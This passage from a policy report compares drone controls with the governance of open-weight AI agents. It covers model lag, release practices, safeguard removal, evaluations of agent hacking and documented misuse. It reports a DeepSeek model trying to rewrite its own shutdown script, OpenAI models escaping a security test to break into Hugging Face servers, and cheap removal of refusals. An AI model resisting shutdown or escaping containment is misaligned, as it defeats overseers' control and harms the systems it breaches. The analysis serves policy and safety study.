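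That month the FCC also proposed to stop imports and sales of some models it had already approved. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) counts nine affected manufacturers and stresses that owners could still fly their aircraft. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) reports that the proposal would affect DJI drones with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying equipment. Farmers, surveyors and search teams use this equipment, so the proposal would mostly affect professionals.

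### What the restrictions cost public agencies

State transport departments use drones to inspect bridges, map construction sites and check slopes for falling rock. The Oregon Department of Aviation's *Impacts of Federal Restrictions on State UAS Programs* (2026) collected responses from 25 states in December 2025 and January 2026. Those states reported at least 467 drones that they had grounded or could no longer use on some projects.

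According to the paper, the FCC's decision was one cause of this, along with a memo from the White House budget office and guidance from the federal highway agency, which restricted the use of foreign drones on federally funded work. Many of the 467 could still fly on projects that a state paid for itself. This caused a problem in emergencies, because a state might send a restricted drone to a landslide and later ask the federal government to cover the cost.

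| State | Drones affected | Reported consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California | 91 of 307 | Banned from all state projects |
| Alaska | 65 of 130 | $1.8 million loss; about $3.9 million to replace |
| Utah | 64 of 70 | About $735,000 for a mixed replacement plan |
| Oregon | 21 of 22 active | One approved drone left in active use |
| Idaho | 8 of 16 | Price of one replacement rose from about $15,000 to over $42,000 |
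| Texas | None | Already used compliant drones |

Percentages can make the disruption look larger than it was. Wisconsin reported grounding its whole fleet, but the count includes only one aircraft there. Texas and South Carolina reported no effect because they had switched to compliant drones earlier.

The national cost is much less certain. The paper puts it at roughly $50 million to $2 billion for state and local agencies and their contractors. The upper figure assumes that local bodies and contractors have eight times as many affected drones as the states. An appendix instead estimates local fleets from the number of counties, towns and transit agencies, and its highest total is about $330 million. Neither the $2 billion nor the $330 million figure is based on a count of local drones. The multiplier of eight is illustrative, and the appendix uses an assumed share of local bodies that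 have drones.

Replacing DJI would be hard even with enough money. DJI made nearly all the drones that sensors detected in the A83 traffic study, while the American maker Skydio made slightly more than 1 percent. DroneXL argues that banning such a dominant supplier without a domestic alternative is "disruption without a plan". It accepts that the security concern was always about data and remote access, which ordinary flight records can't settle. Someone who thinks a war with China is likely may consider $330 million cheap, but it is poor value as a way to prevent smuggling or careless flying.

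### Ways to detect and stop a drone

Defences start at the target, so they don't depend on who made the drone or sold it. They fall into a few broad types:

| Method | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radio receivers | Find a drone that is transmitting, and sometimes its pilot | Miss drones that fly without a radio signal |
| Radar, cameras and microphones | Detect a drone that transmits nothing | Confuse drones with birds or aircraft; buildings and weather get in the way |
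| Jamming | Block the pilot's signals or satellite positioning | Can disrupt other people's radios; does little to a drone that needs neither signal |
| Spoofing and hacking | Mislead the drone or take control of it | Work on some models and may fail after an update |
| Nets, interceptor drones, guns and lasers | Catch the drone or bring it down | The drone or its debris may land on someone |
| Fixed nets, screens and roofs | Keep a drone away without any warning or operator | Protect only what they cover |

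A jammed drone may hover, land, fly home or keep going, depending on its settings. In Myanmar, a jammed drone carrying a bomb fell on a monastery.

The cost of shooting down a drone varies enormously. In 2017 the US general David Perkins said an ally had used a Patriot missile costing about $3 million to shoot down a quadcopter costing about $200. Britain's Ministry of Defence says a shot from its DragonFire laser costs about £10, though this excludes the price of the laser.

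An expensive missile is worth firing at a cheap drone if it saves a bomber, so the drone's price is only part of the calculation. The defender's bigger difficulty is that an attacker can choose where to strike. If equipment and trained staff cost $500,000 per site, a region would need $20 million to protect 40 prisons, stadiums and power stations, and someone with a $1,000 drone could still attack any site outside that group.

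Heavy spending doesn't guarantee protection either. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press analysis of the war with Iran, which found that more than 115 drone or missile strikes claimed by Iran or its allied militias damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with US equipment. A state's missiles and long-range drones are much harder to stop than a hobby quadcopter, but these sites were also better defended than a football ground.

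### Who may stop a drone in the United States

A property owner who sees a drone overhead can legally do very little to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists the laws that restrict a response. Reading a drone's control signals can count as wiretapping, taking over the drone as computer hacking, and shooting it down as destroying an aircraft. Jamming can break communications law.

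Until recently these laws also constrained local police. The GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) found that local officers were supposed to respond first to a drone near an airport, but only four federal departments had express authority to use counter-drone equipment. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies.

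The rule that put the Act into effect, dated 1 July 2026, requires more training for officers to intervene against drones than to detect them. Officers can qualify to detect drones and warn pilots by taking a free online course. Those who jam, seize or destroy drones must take a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama, or a shorter one if they work only in prisons. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that an officer with only the online certificate may not intervene even in an emergency.

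For a police force that wants to protect a football match, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. At least 30 days before, it notifies the FBI through an online portal.
2. At least seven days before, it submits a plan that a senior official has signed and a lawyer has certified.
3. On the day, officers may act only against a credible threat, and in proportion to it.
4. They tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on the equipment, or as soon as is practical.
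5. They report what happened within 48 hours.

Anyone who knowingly skips the required notices or reports can be fined up to $100,000. These steps suit a scheduled sports match better than a sudden threat. Prisons and power stations can get a standing plan that lasts up to a year.

Training is the main bottleneck. By 1 July 2026, with the World Cup already under way, the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with about 18,000 police agencies. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement* (2026) reports more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around the American venues by 20 June, nine days after the tournament began. *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in October, 29 governors asked for more places at the centre and a dedicated course for prison staff.

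Jamming is also legally disputed, because Section 333 of the Communications Act prohibits deliberate interference with licensed radio. The FCC concluded in July that police working within the federal programme could share the federal government's immunity. It also gave them permission to transmit for 180 days, which expires at the end of December 2026 unless the FCC extends it.

CTIA, the trade association for mobile networks, has asked the FCC to reconsider four counter-drone actions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes CTIA's argument that Congress exempted local police from several criminal laws but not from section 333. CTIA also wants police to warn or consult affected networks before jamming, and suggests starting with a monitored trial. Its members have a commercial interest in keeping their frequencies clear, but jamming could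 also prevent people in a stadium from calling an ambulance.

The temporary permission is also limited to specific products that federal agencies have tested and listed. The July rule, by contrast, lets trained officers use any product of an approved type until the agencies list products of that type. A force with an unlisted jammer would therefore apparently need separate permission from the FCC.

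Federal agencies are still working out how to use stronger counter-drone equipment near aircraft. On 9 November 2026, five departments agreed on a joint process for testing and deploying it. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) says they want to avoid interference with aircraft and navigation equipment, and mentions a completed safety assessment of a military laser. Under current law, the local agencies' powers end on 31 December 2031 (FCC, 2026).

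### Europe after the airport closures of 2025

Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for nearly four hours in September 2025 after reports of drones, and other European airports, including Munich and Brussels, closed temporarily that autumn. Governments reacted quickly. Denmark banned all civilian drone flights for the week of a European summit in Copenhagen. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down, and the European Commission proposed a shared network of sensors and interceptors that should start operating by the end of 2026.

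It is less clear what they were reacting to. DroneLife has reported that a Danish investigation found no proof that drones caused the Copenhagen shutdown. There may still have been drones, because a small aircraft at night may leave no trace if no sensor records it. But the American authorities also found no evidence of a drone after the alarm at Newark, so mistaken reports are a real possibility.

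An airport manager who can't check a reported drone sighting has good reason to stop flights, since a delay does much less harm than a collision. A false report can therefore close an airport as effectively as a drone. It would make sense to buy detection equipment before interceptors, because it can also give the manager grounds to reopen after a false report, which interceptors can't do.

Denmark's ban shows that a blanket response mainly burdens people who obey the law. It grounded photographers and surveyors for a week, but anyone who meant to disrupt an airport was already breaking the law.

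### Comparing the two approaches

A restriction on supply can start in a day, as DJI's did, but it leaves most existing drones in circulation. If all sales stopped and owners lost or discarded a quarter of their remaining drones each year, 56 percent (0.75²) would still be in use after two years and 24 percent after five.

An armed group that has 100 drones and uses up 40 a month in attacks will run out in under three months without new supplies. Supply controls therefore put the most pressure on groups that fight with drones every day, provided smugglers can't replace what the controls block. The controls do almost nothing to stop a person who already owns one drone and plans to use it once.

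Defences take longer to set up, because someone has to change the law, buy equipment and train people. Local police waited more than six months after the SAFER SKIES Act for the rule they needed. Once in place, defences can be used against drones sold years ago, home-built aircraft and drones running forked software with no geofence. However, they work only within a few kilometres of the site, and a net protects only the area it covers.

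The two approaches also harm different people. Jammers and flight bans mainly affect people near the protected place while the threat lasts. An import restriction raises prices even for a bridge inspector in Alaska who will never fly near a stadium, whether or not anyone is planning an attack.

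## What governs open-weight AI agents today

Drone makers have to ship motors and batteries, which shops and customs officers can stop. An open-weight agent consists mostly of files that anyone can copy, but it also needs chips to run on and, for many jobs, accounts with other companies.

### The parts of an open-weight agent

An agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model replies with an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the program stops the loop.

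Most of the best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, including GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek's V4 models. In the United States, OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 and the start-up Reflection AI published Beam in October 2026. The agent program usually comes from a different developer than the model. OpenHands and OpenCode write and run code, and OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people message from a chat app. All three are open source and work with many models, so a user can replace the model and keep everything else.

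| Part | Who controls it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer until release, then anyone with a copy | Before release: test, change or withhold them |
| Agent program | Its maintainers, and anyone who forks it | Add a step where a person must approve an action, or remove it |
| Tools on the user's machine | The user | Decide what the agent can reach |
| Computing | Whoever owns the chips, often a cloud company | Refuse a customer or switch off a server |
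| Accounts on outside services | Email providers, banks, code-hosting sites and others | Check identities, limit activity, suspend the account |

The weights are free, but the computing needed to run them holds many people back. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Most K3 users will have to rent a server or pay a company that hosts the model. GLM-5.3 is about a ninth of the size but still too big for a home computer.

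The hardware barrier is falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models from at most a year earlier, according to its overview page, *Open-weight models*. Cloud companies are also a limited check, because they know who pays for a server but generally don't inspect what the customer runs on it.

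### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI has published the clearest method for measuring the gap between open-weight models and the best models overall. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

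"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test. The two may count as level on the generous test, because the uncertainty in each score is larger than the 1.9-point difference.

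Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers train with the public ones in mind. Closed labs also don't release some of their best models.

Other groups have used different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a larger gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be similar overall to a closed model from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task open and closed models can handle.

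| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Open models as a group | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
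| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of four to eight months covers all of these, but it can mislead because a model may match the frontier at one task and trail far behind at another. In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

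The same assessment tested K3 as an agent attacking a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that an open-weight agent can sometimes carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without human help. It doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run company, because the network had no defenders and the evaluators gave the models a way in.

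Such attempts are cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for $85.

### What a developer can do before release

A developer has the most control before it publishes a model's weights. It can test how people could misuse the model, leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, let a few partners try it first, or decide not to publish.

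Because users can retrain an open-weight model, developers should also test the most dangerous versions users could make. In 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, trained a version to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls this approach sensible but points out that OpenAI set its own standard, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without presenting comparable tests.

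Z.ai tried a staged release in August 2026. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company admits that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" late in training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls. Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, and have no fixed date for dropping the requirement. Two weeks is long enough to find some problems with a model, but too short for hospitals and small companies to update their systems.

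DeepSeek has gone further on paper, with a policy published on 3 December 2026 that requires one approval to offer a model on its own online service and another to release it as open weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the policy as a set of conditions that can restrict the release of weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones.

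Comparing a new model with what people can already download makes sense, because withholding the new model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is online. But if every developer uses this test, each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of small increases in danger, each acceptable by comparison, could lead to a model that nobody would have released in one go.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

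Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but owners of the weights can usually undo this training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of text models altered specifically to disable safeguards. It concludes that enough retraining can defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the retraining expensive.

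A more durable approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on text they had filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material. The filtered models resisted these attacks more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

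The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. A bigger limitation for agents is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the team supplied it in the prompt. An agent with a search tool can look up what its model never learned, so filtering does less to prevent misuse of an agent with internet access than of a chatbot running offline on a laptop.

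Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering did not work when OpenAI researchers applied it to gpt-oss. Filtering seems to last when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it targets a habit, such as rudeness, or a very narrow topic. Hacking may be the hardest case, because a model learns to attack and repair software from much the same material.

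Researchers have also tried to make finished models resist retraining. UK AISI's safeguards team reviewed these methods in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* and found that people could undo the current ones within minutes. The leading open models of 2026 provide little evidence on whether such methods could prevent hacking, because their safeguards allowed it even before any retraining. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2.

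### What a developer loses after release

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban customers and replace the model quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after finding that an update had made the model too flattering. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can slow the spread of an open-weight model by taking down the official download and offering a safer version, but existing copies keep working.

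The filters around a hosted model can greatly reduce unsafe behaviour. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI, a safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model tried in 12 percent of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40 percent without them. Anyone who runs the weights at home has no filters unless they add their own.

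Governments also lose the ability to shut down a model through its developer once people have downloaded the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A similar letter to Z.ai could not disable the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

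### Laws in Europe, the United States and China

The EU AI Act partly exempts open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the first two duties. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. All developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

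A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to people who build on an open model, because such models are hard to monitor after release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law has separate rules for open weights. Reporting under both laws depends on the developer finding out about an incident, which is much less likely when the model runs on someone else's server.

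These thresholds have missed many of the leading open models. Epoch AI's estimates of training calculations include:

| Model | Release | Estimated calculations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% | 4.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 49% | 4.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 5.8% |

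Kimi K3 is much larger and may well exceed the European threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities are dangerous enough, and California's law can cover a developer because of a different model that exceeds the limit. Even so, the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to risk when developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor but more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws.

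China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, covers both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, it deals mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous abilities. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source and to keep AI secure and controllable. Some observers took his support for open source as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because Chinese officials have long insisted on both development and security without settling which comes first.

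The US has no binding federal rule on releasing weights. A voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### The American dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Chinese open models were already spreading abroad. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the argument K3 set off in Silicon Valley over whether to ban them.

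On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 through large-scale distillation, meaning that it was trained on answers from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said Moonshot had reached restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

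Neither the Entity List nor a ban under emergency economic powers would remove a model from the internet. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an opinion article against a ban, Stout (2026) explains that the Entity List controls what Americans send to a company and doesn't stop them from downloading what it publishes. A ban under emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts used against parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. Stout thinks the government should focus on companies that provide access to models, because they can see suspicious accounts and payments.

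More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls this position ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year.

By mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation, as Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Members of Congress have proposed narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, along with any "derivative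 models". Enforcing the limit on derivative models would require a way to trace the origin of a model that has been renamed and retrained. UK AISI compares the available techniques to fingerprinting, and says people can get round them with some effort.

Anthropic made its models harder to distil. By its own figures, which it gave customers in October, it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent.

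The government has also tightened export controls on chips. A rule on remote access to advanced chips, issued by the Commerce Department's export control bureau, took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026). Data centres abroad now need a licence to use such chips to supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it doesn't restrict someone in Ohio who runs K3 on a rented American server.

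### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes that agents carry an identifier when they deal with websites, companies or other agents. The identifier might show them that they are dealing with an AI agent, which model it uses and who is responsible for it. If an agent placed thousands of bogus orders on a shop's site, the shop could then block that agent or contact its operator without blocking other people's agents.

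A company that hosts agents can attach an identifier to each one. With an open-weight agent, the user controls the program and can leave the identifier out, much as the owner of a home-built drone can remove its Remote ID module. An identifier scheme would therefore depend on the services that agents visit. A bank could refuse agents without an identifier, or let them read pages but not move money. The scheme would also need a cryptographic signature to stop one agent from copying another's identifier.

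An agent can still pose as a person by using an ordinary browser and somebody's account. Services can demand more proof of identity to prevent this, but doing so reduces everyone else's privacy. None of the laws above requires a general identifier for agents, and the proposal does not say who would issue identifiers or who could look up the name linked to one.

### Using the lag to prepare

If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, defenders have some time before anyone can download a model that has it. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, called this period an "adaptation buffer" in 2025. She argued that governments should watch what frontier models can do and use the buffer to strengthen defences. They should not rely on stopping the spread of AI abilities, she argued, because matching any given ability gets cheaper every year and the controls would have to become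 more and more intrusive.

The preparations depend on the danger. Software companies can use closed models to find and fix flaws before open models can exploit them. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests more carefully, which Özcan and colleagues recommend as one of several measures against biological misuse.

For hacking, UK AISI found that the buffer had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. A hospital that needs nine months to replace its vulnerable equipment would finish two to five months late. Anything that delays imitation, such as Anthropic's measures against distillation, should lengthen the buffer.

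In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out four months later. Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from January or February, before the jump. Open-weight models therefore probably still lacked the April abilities when GLM-5.3 came out, but on the same estimate they would have caught up in October or November.

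Browser makers sometimes publish a security fix in their source code before users receive the update, which leaves a much shorter buffer. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Extra months of general preparation won't help with this unless companies also get updates to users faster.

An Astral Codex Ten post argues that governments are unlikely to prepare at all, because voters resent the burden of precautions until something goes wrong. It predicts that a damaging but survivable attack will come first and that governments will then restrict open models. This is a plausible account of politics, but it assumes that the first serious incident will be survivable.

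### Documented misuse

Criminals already misuse open-weight models. Altered image generators are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. Researchers have also found text models retrained for malicious tasks. These models produce images or text on request and don't act over many steps, as agents do.

There is far less evidence about agents. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that used an open-weight Qwen model to write commands, which it then ran on infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. LameHug was simple compared with current agents, and it used a copy of the model hosted by an outside company, which could have cut off its access.

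The best-known case of hacking by an agent involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code program against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed because the activity passed through its servers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have been able to see the activity, and investigators would have had only the traces left on the victims' networks. The shortage of reported cases involving open-weight agents is therefore weak evidence that they have done little harm.

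Defenders use open models too. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replied that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

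## Which drone lessons carry over to open-weight agents

Each of the main drone controls has a rough AI counterpart. If the drone record is a good guide, the AI versions should work about as follows:

| Drone control | AI counterpart | Who must cooperate | Careless use | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct | Licences and the rules of model repositories | Developers, hosting sites and users | Informs people who read the rules | Little effect on anyone who needs no help |
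| Geofences | Training a model to refuse harmful requests | The developer, then whoever holds the weights | Stops some obvious mistakes | Little effect once someone removes the refusals |
| Remote ID | Agent identifiers | Users and the services that agents visit | Lets a service contact the person responsible | Little effect unless services turn away agents without one |
| Limits on sales and parts | Limits on computing and hosting | Chip makers, cloud companies and governments | Almost none | Slows large operations more than small ones |
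| Counter-drone defence | Security of the systems that agents act on | Owners of those systems | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, whatever the model |

Someone might use an agent carelessly, by asking it to tidy a shared drive without checking what it can delete, or misuse it deliberately, by telling it to break into someone else's drive.

### Codes of conduct and model norms

A code of conduct works on people who want something from whoever wrote it. Someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing from the developer to run it. If both claims are true, the developer's rules won't stop that person from misusing the model.

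The drone record supports the claim about codes. ArduPilot's maintainers could refuse to review code or answer questions, but Ukraine's security service didn't need them to do either. The claim about downloaded models needs a qualification. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that people who use an open-weight model depend on its developer more than users of open-source software do. Users of an open-weight model can adjust the weights, but without the training data they can't rebuild the model or take it in a new direction. Even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned its Llama 2 model into Llama 3.

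An open-weight developer has some power over its users as a group because it can stop publishing new versions. It can't withhold a new version from one bad user, because a version put online for hospitals is also available to fraudsters.

Model licences can at least forbid particular uses, whereas ArduPilot's licence does not allow such bans. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 bans a list of uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Goldman Sachs and AT&T use Llama, and their lawyers have presumably reviewed the terms. But Nobel and colleagues also mention versions of Llama with every safeguard removed, whose makers plausibly broke the licence.

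Repositories, the websites where people download models, have a little more influence. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed models that people had modified to stop them refusing requests. Three Hugging Face accounts had produced 52 percent of the repackaged versions, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Closing those accounts would make such models harder to find for a while, which could inconvenience casual users. But each original had been repackaged an average of 2.4 times, often under other accounts and on other sites, so a determined user will find another copy.

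### Geofences and trained refusals

The argument from geofences to refusals goes like this:

1. Built-in limits that owners can remove mainly restrain careless users.
2. People who hold a model's weights can remove its trained refusals.
3. So trained refusals mainly restrain careless users.

Removing refusals from an open-weight model is at least as easy as removing a geofence from a drone. Nobel and colleagues put the cost at under $200 for a dedicated bad actor, which is no more than owners paid to remove DJI's limits in 2017. The bigger difference is that once one person has removed a model's refusals, everyone else can download the result, and the developer can't update it. Each drone owner had to pay or do the work, and DJI could block the method with an update.

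The best defence of geofences is that removing the limits from one drone leaves them in place on all the others. This defence doesn't carry over to open-weight models, because once one person removes a model's refusals and shares the result, everyone else can use that copy.

It is harder to say which kind of removal is more common, because DJI never published how many of its customers had modified their drones. 10a Labs found 3,471 original models without refusals on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026. Removing refusals became much easier in late 2025, and output rose from about 89 such models a month to 338. Repackaged versions and related files brought the total to 12,360 repositories. Hugging Face already hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, so the modified ones were probably no more than about 6 percent.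 These figures count files, though, and the number of users per file could range from one to a million.

Many people who remove refusals may have no wish to hurt anyone. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models with refusals removed. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Modifications to DJI drones also attracted customers with mixed motives, partly because DJI's no-fly zones blocked pilots who had permission to fly. Overcautious refusals probably create demand in the same way. Astral Codex Ten complains about how quickly the closed model Claude Fable refused questions about biology. A student who keeps getting such refusals has a reason to look for a model that never refuses.

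Refusals may also help careless users less than the argument implies. A geofence can detect a beginner flying too close to a runway, whatever they intend. But a careless agent user usually makes a harmless request, such as clearing out old customer records, which gives the agent no reason to refuse. The agent then deletes the wrong records.

Careless users can even weaken a model's safety training without noticing, whereas adjusting a drone's camera doesn't disable its geofence. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning people did this by retraining a model for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

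Permissions would help careless users more. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source website software Drupal, describes an agent that proposes deleting an article from a website. The publishing software determines whether the agent may delete it, whether anyone can restore it and whether the system records the action. Such limits resemble the fences that ArduPilot owners draw for themselves, which protect the owner's property better than they protect strangers.

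### Remote ID and agent identifiers

Remote ID helps trace a pilot only if the drone broadcasts it. People who run open-weight agents can also leave out an identifier, so identifiers should mainly help trace those willing to cooperate.

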